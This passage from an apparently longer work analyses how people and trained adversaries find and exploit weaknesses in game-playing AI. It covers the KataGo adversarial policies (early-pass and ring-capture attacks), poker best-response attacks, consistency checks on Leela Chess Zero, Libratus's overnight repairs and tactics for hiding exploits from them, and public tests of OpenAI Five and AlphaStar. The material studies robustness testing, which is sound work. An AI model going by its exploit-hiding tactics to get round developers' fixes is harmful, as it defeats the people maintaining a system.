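KataGo's search builds a tree of positions using its network's move probabilities and estimates of the chance of winning. On each visit, the program follows a path down the tree from the current position, adds one new position at the end, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. People usually measure how much a Go program searches by the number of visits per move.

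At each step of the walk, the program chooses the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree, including the point itself, and n(c) is the number examined after c. The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the program has hardly tried, and the constant α sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it assumes the opponent also looks for the best move.

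This assumption makes a search bad at finding traps. Suppose a move gives the adversary a 1% chance of winning if the victim finds the one correct reply, and 99% otherwise. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the correct reply and gives the move a value close to 1%. But if the victim's network plays that reply only 5% of the time, the adversary's actual chance of winning is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%.

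On the adversary's own turns, its search uses the rule above with its own network. On the victim's turns, it gives the position to the victim's network and picks a reply at random according to that network's probabilities. This is an almost exact model of a victim that plays without search, although the basic model leaves out KataGo's averaging of its output over rotated and reflected boards.

A victim that searches may find replies that its network alone would miss, so Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns in the adversary's search tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it only in small tests and modelled the victim with its network alone during training. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary had lost. In four of them, the adversary could have made the decisive capture immediately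 or on its next turn, but let the victim escape. In some of these, it had wrongly predicted that the victim would not defend.

### From weak victims to strong ones

KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned from games against the frozen victim. It trained only on positions where it was to move, because it was meant to beat the victim, not imitate it. Its network was small, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation that Latest's network needed.

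The adversary started with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game to a strong KataGo and had no wins to learn from. KataGo's own training method partly solved this, because it also trains the network to predict things like which player will own each point at the end of the game, and the network can learn this even from losses.

The other part was a curriculum, a planned series of increasingly strong victims. For the first attack, the researchers used six KataGo networks, starting about a quarter of the way through its training and ending with Latest, all without search. The adversary moved on to the next network whenever it won more than half its games. For the second attack, they started with a much earlier and smaller network and worked up through 11 networks to Latest. They then let Latest search, first with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8 and eventually 131,072. From 2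 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the next increase.

### The first attack: an early pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search. It took one corner and let the victim control most of the rest of the board, where the adversary had only scattered stones that any human player would consider dead. The victim then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with those stones still on the board. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scored its corner and the victim got nothing for the empty points around the adversary's scattered stones.

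In a sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. The researchers think KataGo misjudged them because they arose very rarely in its games against itself.

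Wang and colleagues report that some people did not think this was a real mistake. The victim had already won under human conventions, and KataGo has optional settings that make it pass as a person would. Perhaps the victim had learned or been set to play like a person, and the researchers had then counted the board by a different rule.

They replied that they had switched those settings off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and had trained on games under almost exactly these rules. The program's author estimated that such games made up a few percent of the training games, growing to 10% or even 20%, a share at least as large as that of any other combination of rules. This is a good answer to the claim that KataGo was playing a different game, since it lost under the rules it had been set to play by.

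The critics' point still matters in a match against a person, because the trick gains nothing if the two sides remove dead stones before counting, as human players do. The trick also works only against a program that hardly searches. With 8 visits per move, Latest lost only 15% of its games to this adversary, or 88% when the adversary used the search that took more computation, and with 32 visits it was safe from both. Without search, it was vulnerable even to much cruder methods, such as a program that placed random stones around the edge of the board and won about 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the bonus points.

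The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the changed program. They trained a second adversary against this version. It captures a large group during play, so its method doesn't depend on how dead stones are counted.

### The second attack: a ring of stones

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a group in a closed ring, then captures it. In the simplified position below, KataGo's stones are X and the adversary's are O. Dots and small letters are empty points. The rest of the board isn't shown, and the adversary's outer stones are safe.

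```
. . . . O . . . .
. . O O a O O . .
. O X X X X X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O d O X O .
. O X O O c X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O b O O . .
. . . . O . . . .
```

KataGo's ring of 16 stones surrounds seven enemy stones, while other enemy stones surround the ring. The ring has three liberties, at a, b and c, and the seven stones inside have two, at c and d.

If it is KataGo's turn, it can save the ring by playing c. The stones inside then have only d left, and KataGo captures them on its next move whatever the adversary does. This gives the ring plenty of room inside and makes it safe.

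But if KataGo plays somewhere else, the adversary plays a, and the ring is lost although it still has two liberties. If KataGo then plays b or c, the adversary captures the ring by playing the other. If KataGo instead plays elsewhere for another two moves, the adversary fills both remaining liberties and captures the ring.

A beginner who counts carefully can work this out, but KataGo's network tends to rate a ring as very safe whatever its real situation. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone along a group and doesn't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times, so the three in the diagram might be counted as six or nine.

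The researchers tested whether the ring itself causes the error. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, enough to break the ring but not to change who was winning or which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. This is strong evidence that the closed ring matters, though it doesn't show that repeated counting is the reason.

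Search could correct the mistake only if it reaches the capture. The network scores the positions before that as safe, so the search is unlikely to examine a defence. KataGo with some search would probably avoid a trap as short as the one in the diagram, but the traps that beat high-search victims are longer. In 25 games lost by a KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to save the group, compared with 6.4 in games against a victim that searched much less. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

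One game against a victim with 1,600 visits shows how slowly the adversary works. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones that looked dead. From move 74 it used them to surround KataGo's stones nearby, and over the next hundred moves KataGo formed a ring around the square. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, when the adversary closed the last way out.

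The researchers did not program the adversary to use rings, and they learned of the weakness only through its training. Earlier in training, the adversary won by surrounding a large group with many single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. This worked only when KataGo played without search. The adversary switched mostly to rings about halfway through training, but it began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near the end, when its traps had become longer.

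### Win rates and cost

The table gives the second adversary's results against Latest in its normal form, without the restriction on passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The intervals use the same Wilson formula as the example of the chess program and the pawn.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
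| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

The headline figure of more than 97% comes from the games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won 95.7% of games at the same setting against the version with restricted passing, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of that restriction.

More search clearly helps KataGo, but 50 games are too few to show that 10 million visits are better than one million. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made the losing mistake with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

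"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that the KataGo network Latest plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits. It bases these estimates on the sum of rating differences along a chain of programs and human players. This method assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones, which isn't true of the adversary. But KataGo's strength in ordinary games isn't in much doubt.

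Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor often used for training neural networks. That was at most about 14% of the computation used to train Latest, which took at least 15,881 V100 days. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but many of them took a lot of computation because the victim was searching deeply. Training the first adversary took only 20 V100 days and 92,000 games.

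A preparation team could manage with less than the full training. After 1,206 processor-days, the second adversary was already winning 94% of its games at 4,096 visits against the version with restricted passing. Doing that much training in the eight weeks Kramnik had with Deep Fritz would still take more than 20 such processors running day and night.

These results are for a KataGo network from 2022. The developers have since trained the program on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still beat a newer version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

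### How a person learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then played without computer help against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available at the time on the online server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported the result after the Financial Times did. With so few games, the 95% interval for his win rate runs from about 70% to 99%, but no human would normally expect to win even half.

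Pelrine also gave the program three, then five, then nine free stones at the start, and won each time. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

He places a small group where the program will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. He has to make the capture certain before the program's evaluation changes and it starts to defend. He must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36 and he had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

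This takes considerable skill. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, Pelrine was 6 dan amateur when he was active, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and most readers probably couldn't do it themselves. The adversary itself is a poor player. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, beat the second adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the first by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project. On KGS, where anyone could play the second adversary for a month, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

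Pelrine could learn one plan from the adversary's games, though not how to play Go well. He already knew how to fight for territory, and he could adapt the plan to whatever the program did. The most practical way to use a trained adversary before a match is probably to have it find a weakness, then have a strong player work out how to exploit that weakness in games where he can't consult the adversary.

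### Other Go programs

The adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), a program that had beaten top professionals. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

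Older versions of KataGo were not always easier to beat. An attack that worked on Latest also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a very early one. The team's expert noticed that the early version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group under attack.

The weakness also isn't limited to the type of network KataGo used. For a later study, the researchers trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network design from image recognition. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original adversary, with no further training, beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

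People again did better than the adversary. Wang and colleagues report that others have used the ring attack by hand against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. So keeping the match version secret only partly protects a program that resembles one anybody can download. Shogi had a similar problem when many developers built on Bonanza's public code.

### Automated searches in poker and chess

An attacker doesn't always need to train a network. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, describes a simple method called local best response. It requires the probability that the victim would take each action with each possible hand. After every action, it uses these probabilities to update how likely the victim is to hold each hand. It then looks one action ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again.

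Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and the method considers a bet of b chips. If the victim folds with probability F, and the attacker would win with probability w after a call, the expected gain is

F × 100 + (1 − F) × [w × (100 + b) − (1 − w) × b].

With b = 100, F = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the expected gain from betting is 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 80) = 44 chips. If the attacker checks instead and has a 30% chance of winning overall, the expected gain is 30 chips, so the attacker bets.

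With this method, Lisý and Bowling won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition program they tested, whereas a player who always folds loses 0.75 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Most of the loss came from how the programs grouped similar hands and played them alike. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) instead attributes the loss to how the programs converted unfamiliar bet sizes into sizes they were built to handle.

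Local best response can also miss a weakness. One of the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested treated every hand separately but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to those same bets, it lost about half a big blind per hand, even though a full best response would have won 0.09 big blinds per hand.

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack, a learned approximate best response, which also uses the victim's own network to predict its replies and trains against a victim that searches more and more. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of its Go games against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero that used no search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the copy played at a level between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human, so the KataGo attack faced a stronger victim.

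Other automated tests look for misjudged positions without playing any games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero for contradictory evaluations. For example, the evaluation should be the same before and after a player's only legal move. It should also stay nearly the same after the program's recommended move, and when the two sides swap positions on a mirrored board. Rotating the board should not change the evaluation of a position without pawns or castling rights.

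The recommended-move check covered 400,000 positions, with 400 visits each. In about 120 of them (0.03%), the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to zero. Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

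The checks take little computation and are easy to run on a practice copy, but a contradiction is useful in a match only if the player can reach a similar position. For the rotation check, Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but it searched artificial positions without pawns, and such positions are rare in master games.

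Recent work has extended these ideas to programs that learn during play and to models that aren't conventional game engines. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against earlier versions of itself and learns to adjust to an opponent's mistakes. Unlike the KataGo attack, it doesn't need a separate training run for each victim. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on neural networks that generate chess moves one after another, as a language model generates words. One attacker always plays the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply from the network. Nagase's unpromoted bishop had a similar effect on Selene in 2015, but he found that move by hand.

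## Weaknesses found in live play of poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Players who meet a program at a public event usually have no copy to practice against, so they have to look for weaknesses in games that count. The developers can study the same games and respond. How much the players find depends heavily on how many people are looking, how many games they get, whether they know their opponent is a program, and what changes the developers make overnight.

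### Libratus and Claudico

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each player has two hidden cards, up to five shared cards are dealt face up, and in each of four betting rounds a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017, four specialists in this game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands in 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of them played about 1,500 hands a day.

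Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, the program they built, and its match against four professionals. The prize fund was $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. A player who shared a good idea was therefore helping his rivals for the money. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) places Les and McAulay in the casino and the other two in an office upstairs. By the usual account, the organisers dealt mirrored hands, so that a player upstairs held the cards that Libratus held against his partner downstairs. This cancels much of the luck, but partners have to sit apart so they can't tell each other which cards are coming.

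Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Net Literacy's *AI poker bot are beating the worlds best players* (2019). Brown and Sandholm give the margin as 0.147 big blinds per hand, and Libratus also beat each player individually. GeekWire reported 14.7 big blinds per game, but that is the margin per 100 hands. If the hands are treated as independent, the p-value is 0.0002, so a margin this large would be very unlikely to come from luck.

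Two years earlier, Claudico, a program from the same university, had lost to human players by about 733,000 chips over 80,000 hands, or roughly 0.092 big blinds per hand. Net Literacy writes that the players noticed its odd weaknesses and beat it soundly, and that the researchers then rewrote several key parts. Kim and Les played in both matches, so two of the four players already knew how a program of this kind could fail.

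### What the players could learn in a day

The four professionals spent hours every night going through the day's hands for weaknesses in the program's play, and came back each morning with new plans (TribLive, *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, 2017). They had about 6,000 new hands each time, which is a small sample given how noisy poker results are.

The p-value for the whole match implies a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds per hand. Working backwards, the result of a single hand varied with a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, so the standard error after n hands is roughly

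14 / √n big blinds per hand.

Over one day's 6,000 hands, the standard error is 0.18 big blinds per hand, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.35 either way. That is more than twice Libratus's average lead, so the players could easily have a winning day against a program that was beating them. Even if they found a huge weakness, such as a raise that gained an extra big blind each time they used it, they would need about (1.96 × 14)², or 750, uses before they could tell from the chips alone that it worked. At 100 uses a day, that would take over a week.

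Looking at what the program does is much quicker. If Libratus folds to a certain raise 50 times in 100, the players know its folding rate to within about ten percentage points and can calculate whether it folds too often. By some accounts, the hand records also showed the cards Libratus had folded, which opponents don't normally see, so the players could check directly which hands it was giving up.

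### How Libratus chose what to repair overnight

The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work out in advance. Libratus therefore began with a strategy that Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, calculated for a simplified game with only some of the possible bet sizes. In the first two betting rounds it mostly followed the blueprint and rounded any other bet to a nearby size in the blueprint. Rounding a $101 bet to $100 is safe, but a $150 bet probably requires a different response from either a $100 or a $200 bet.

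Opponents of earlier poker programs could look for bets that rounded badly. Libratus largely fixed this weakness in the later rounds by calculating a new response to the actual bet. Brown and Sandholm tested the technique on a small version of poker, where they could measure exploitability exactly. Exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand with rounding and 119 with the new calculation. Libratus also varied the size of its own bets in these rounds by a random amount of up to 8% in either direction, changed from hand to hand, so the players kept facing sizes they hadn't studied.

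The nightly repair dealt with the first of the early rounds. After each day's play, Libratus took the first-round bet sizes that the four players together had used most. It chose three of them based on how often each had occurred and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint. Three was as many as the available computers could typically handle in 24 hours. Libratus then calculated a strategy for answering each size, and added the answer to its blueprint if the calculation had settled well enough by morning.

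One simple way to combine the two criteria is to multiply them. In this invented example, the blueprint includes raises to $200, $250, $300 and $400.

| Players' raise | Times used that day | Distance from nearest known size | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 | 400 | $25 | 10,000 |
| $350 | 150 | $50 | 7,500 |
| $260 | 600 | $10 | 6,000 |
| $325 | 100 | $25 | 2,500 |

The program would work overnight on $275, $350 and $260. The raise to $325 would stay as it was, even if it was the one that won money, because profit is not a criterion for selection.

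Four players who pool their findings discover a good raise sooner, but if all four then use it, they push it to the top of that night's list. They would do better to use it seldom, or to hide it among other odd raises that lose little money and keep the computers busy. Both tricks reduce their winnings, since a weakness used seldom earns little. Libratus had 19 nights between the first day and the last, so it could add at most 57 sizes, which is plenty if the players rely on a handful.

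Most programs that learn from an opponent try to exploit his mistakes, which makes them exploitable too. Libratus mostly avoided this by using the players' bets only to decide which bet sizes to study, then calculating responses intended to hold up against any opponent. One riskier kind of repair left the usual alternative bet size out of the calculation, and Libratus used it only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time.

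### How much the repairs mattered

"It seems like you're playing against a tougher opponent every day," Les said, as quoted in TribLive's *No bluff supercomputer outwits humans in poker rematch*. But according to the same report, the humans as a group never led. Libratus was ahead before it had repaired much, so the repairs can't explain the whole result.

Measuring the effect of the repairs would take a second match with them switched off, which nobody played. Les's impression could also come partly from tiredness, the changing bet sizes, or plans that had looked good because of one lucky day. The best evidence that Libratus didn't need the repairs to be a strong player comes from its games against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program. Libratus won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 28 thousandths, using its blueprint and its fresh calculation in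 later rounds.

The nightly repair matters more for how a player should prepare. Deep Blue's team could also change its program between games, but Kasparov didn't know whether it had, whereas Libratus's opponents could expect changes every morning. They faced a fixed program for only one day at a time, and by the calculation above, a day's results could prove little. A weakness was most useful if the players could recognise it by reasoning about a few dozen hands and exploit it before the evening.

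According to Communications of the ACM, the computing totaled about 25 million core hours, including the work during play and at night. A developer with one ordinary computer couldn't have copied this method in 2017.

### OpenAI's one-on-one program in 2017

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold, buys items and gains abilities. Groups of weak computer-controlled fighters, called creeps, march towards the enemy along three lanes guarded by towers. Some tournaments also have one-on-one games, in which a player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower.

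In August 2017, OpenAI brought a one-on-one program that had learned by playing against itself to The International, Dota 2's main championship. On the Monday, the professional player Pajkatt lost two games to it but won one by buying a magic wand unusually early, which let him heal in the middle of a fight. The program was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent who had a wand that early.

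OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the developers' response. They added the wand to the list of items that the program could buy in training. By Wednesday a new version had started losing a lot of health at the start of each game to lure its opponent forward, which worked against other copies of the program. Further self-play later taught the program to counter the lure, but the developers had no time to wait, so they used Monday's version for the opening moments and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished 20 minutes before the next professional, Arteezy, arrived, and he lost all ten games.

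On Monday the professionals had all agreed that Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, would work out how to beat the program. He lost 6–0 to Thursday's version and called it unbeatable. He also played Wednesday's version, and OpenAI records that "he goes 2–1", which seems to mean he won two of the three games. If so, one day of training turned a program he could beat into one he couldn't, though nine games are too few to be sure.

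Then OpenAI let the public try. Players at the event had over 1,000 games in which to beat the program by any means they liked, and three methods worked:

- A player could attract the enemy creeps as soon as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map. With no creeps to support it, the program eventually lost its tower.
- Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a hero faster than the program's at the start. That was enough for one quick kill, and the player then had to get a second.
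- Several very good players simply hit the program's hero with three to five accurate spells in the first moments and killed it.

Someone also tried, without success, to distract the program with the couriers that carry items. The creep trick takes little skill and is the purest example of anti-computer play here, because it would achieve almost nothing against a person. The third method is ordinary good play.

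The professionals were better players than most of the public, but they had only a few games each and were trying to win a normal match, while people with nothing to lose could try absurd ideas. According to *Open AI Five* (Kollortz, 2019), a professional first beat the program with normal play on 7 September, about a month after Pajkatt's win.

### OpenAI Five before its public test

The five-player program, OpenAI Five, was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. It played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes, and a separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes on its team. The program chose each action at random according to the network's probabilities, so an opponent couldn't win by memorising a sequence of moves.

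In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game to exploit the program's supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play, but the plan failed badly. The program had lost two matches at the 2018 championship, but OpenAI (2019) reports that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one, so it is doubtful that studying the old losses would have helped much. OpenAI had also moved the program to a new release of Dota 2 only eight days before the match.

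PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* described two weaknesses in the program in 2018. Human players escaped from fights by turning invisible, and the program put its wards, the items that reveal part of the map, in useless places. OpenAI knew about both problems, but players were still exploiting them the following spring.

### Checking the results of the 2019 Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. The stated purpose was to find out whether people could exploit the program or beat it reliably. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. That is a win rate of 99.4%.

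But 3,140 of those wins came from games that the humans abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. OpenAI counted these as wins because the program never gave up. This is reasonable for a score, since most people who leave are losing, but games abandoned so early are little use for finding the program's weaknesses. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* also gives 4,075 wins, although its 99.4% comes from the total that includes abandoned games.

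Sources differ on how many teams beat the bot. Berner and colleagues count 29, while Player.One (2019) gives 22. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If that is right, those four teams had at least 19 wins, and a total of 29 winning teams would require at least 44. Human teams won only 42 games, which is consistent with 22 winning teams but not 29. The difference may come from how OpenAI counted teams whose members changed, but all the detailed accounts include the one team's ten wins.

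### Who beat OpenAI Five, and how

The average team played a little over two games and won none. The first human win came after 459 games, more than six hours into the event, when the Thai professional team Alpha Red won in about 45 minutes.

GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games. If this means all their wins divided by all their games, they played about 175 games, or six to eight per team, and kept trying for longer than the other teams did. The 24% overstates their skill because it includes only teams that had won, and a team that played once and got lucky counts as 100%. Still, the 115 people on winning teams were strong players. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and a rating of about 5,000 was enough to put a player in the top 5%.

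The team with ten wins is a different matter. Even a team with an even chance in each game wins ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. This team had almost certainly found a method that worked repeatedly, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes it:

- The players avoided team fights, where the program was at its best. They spread out and attacked buildings in different lanes, which players call split-pushing.
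- They killed enemy creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are near, so the program couldn't finish its own attacks.
- They used invisibility to hit a building and escape.
- They bought items that damage buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed, because the program was slow to defend it.

Each of these is a normal tactic in games between humans. The combination worked because the program responded poorly every time. In Vice's *We Will Win*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman similarly said that the winning teams exploited every weakness they could find, built up resources gradually and never let the program have a fair fight.

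Some weaknesses came from handwritten scripts. nadipity, an OpenAI team member who answered questions on Reddit during the event, explained that a script decided when the program bought wards and other consumable items. Other developers confirmed that the program couldn't see the area covered by one hero's spell and would walk into it, then leave when it started to take damage. Brockman pointed out that training can't repair a scripted part, whereas the program could in principle learn to deal with invisibility. A player who could tell which weaknesses were scripted would know which were likely to last.

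### What thousands of testers added

Players shared their discoveries on Reddit and Discord throughout the event. The Swedish player Wagamama was optimistic because the program was fixed: "They are not learning, but we humans are." WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* also reports that OpenAI had switched learning off. OpenAI's training run continued until 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, but by these accounts the public version didn't learn from its games.

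If each game has a chance p of exposing a weakness, then the chance that at least one of N games does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The first win took 459 games. If each game had a one in 459 chance of a win, five games, about as many as a professional gets in an exhibition match, would give about a 1% chance of at least one win. A thousand games would give an 89% chance, and the 4,117 that people played to the end would make a win practically certain. This calculation crudely assumes that all games are alike, but it shows why players in an open event can find weaknesses that a few excellent players miss. The winners' high ratings suggest that skill also mattered a great deal, at least for turning a weakness into a win.

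Finding a weakness is also easier than spreading knowledge of it. When Vice wrote its report, the program had won 1,923 games and lost 9, one of which was under investigation. It lost 33 of the 5,325 games played after that. The humans' success rate rose from about 0.5% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance. Nobody had beaten the program twice in a row by the time of the report, so nearly all of the ten-win team's wins came later, and without that team the rate didn't rise at all.

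Although thousands of people read the same advice, the average team's chances did not noticeably improve within four days. Weaker teams may have joined later, which would hide some improvement. But the winning method was also hard to carry out, since five people had to coordinate, avoid being caught for most of an hour, and know when to attack. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that works against hand-written programs. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the program could still be exploited, since one team did so ten times.

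The Arena lasted only four days, and OpenAI retired the program from competition afterwards. If the same version had been available for another month, more teams might have learned the method, or someone might have simplified it, as chess masters did with blockades in online games against Rybka.

### AlphaStar and a different agent in each game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played private matches against two professionals, beating Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0 and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0.

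DeepMind had trained a league of agents, including some meant to exploit the others, and used a different one for each of a player's five games. If MaNa noticed in the first game that the agent attacked early and left its base open, he couldn't assume the agent in the second would do the same.

Suppose there are five agents, and for each one there is a special plan that beats it 90% of the time but wins only 10% against the other four. Against a single fixed agent, a player who finds the right plan wins 90% of his games. Against an agent chosen at random each time, the same plan wins

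0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

In the terms used for rock-paper-scissors at the start, the five agents together are one fixed opponent that makes a random choice before each game. With hundreds of games, a player could learn what each agent does, recognise it in the first few minutes of a game and switch to the right plan. MaNa had five games, so he could hope to reuse only the weaknesses that most of the agents shared.

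### The live game that MaNa won

DeepMind showed the recordings on 24 January 2019, and MaNa then played one more game live and won. OpenAI later noted that, up to that point, both its own program and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost in live matches.

MaNa put two powerful ground units into a flying transport and dropped them at the back of AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar's army came back to defend, he picked them up and flew out of reach. When the army left, he dropped them again. AlphaStar kept turning its whole force around, although a few defenders or one suitable flying unit would have stopped the drops. Meanwhile MaNa built up his own army, which won the main battle.

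He found and exploited this weakness within a single game. The program couldn't adjust because it had finished learning before the game began. A human opponent would probably have changed his defence after the second or third drop.

The agent MaNa beat was new, different from those that had defeated him five times in December. The December agents could take in everything visible on the map at once. DeepMind had trained the new one to look through a movable camera, as a person does, and for only seven days. DeepMind's internal ratings put it almost level with the earlier type, but those ratings came from games against other agents, so they might not reveal a weakness that only a person would look for. One game isn't enough to separate the effects of MaNa's experience against the earlier agents, the camera, the shorter training and luck.

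### Why AlphaStar played anonymously

In July 2019 AlphaStar began playing on StarCraft II's public ranking system in Europe. Players could opt in to possibly facing it, but nobody told them when they were playing it. Blizzard, the game's publisher, said anonymity would keep the games as close as possible to normal ranked matches and keep conditions the same across games.

The reasoning is sound if the aim is to measure ordinary strength. When people know they are playing a program, some try tricks they would never use against a person, and some give up early, as players did in 3,140 Arena games. If word of a weakness had spread, AlphaStar's later opponents would also have had an easier task than its first ones, and its rating would have depended on the order of the games. The final version reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three races, and DeepMind rated it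 above 99.8% of active players.

Anonymity is close to the worst arrangement for finding weaknesses. A player who unknowingly beats AlphaStar doesn't know that the win is worth studying, and one who loses doesn't know that the same opponent will make the same mistake tomorrow and can't ask for another game to check. In the formula for the Arena, the number of games stays the same, but hardly any of them count as deliberate trials. Players compared recordings and tried to guess which accounts belonged to AlphaStar, but even a correct guess didn't let them choose it as an opponent.

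AlphaStar's ranking therefore measures how well it did against good players who were playing normally. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate came from a harder test, because people shared its weaknesses with each other over four days of play, although many of the teams it faced were far weaker than a StarCraft II Grandmaster.

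## Repairing a known weakness

When an opponent beats a program twice in the same way, the developer first has to replay the game with the match settings and find the first move at which the program's evaluation was badly wrong. If that move came from the opening book, a few edits may be enough. If the program recorded the position incorrectly or tried an illegal move, it has a bug. If it calculated normally and still scored a losing position as winning, it has a blind spot, which takes much longer to repair.

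### Changing the book or adding randomness

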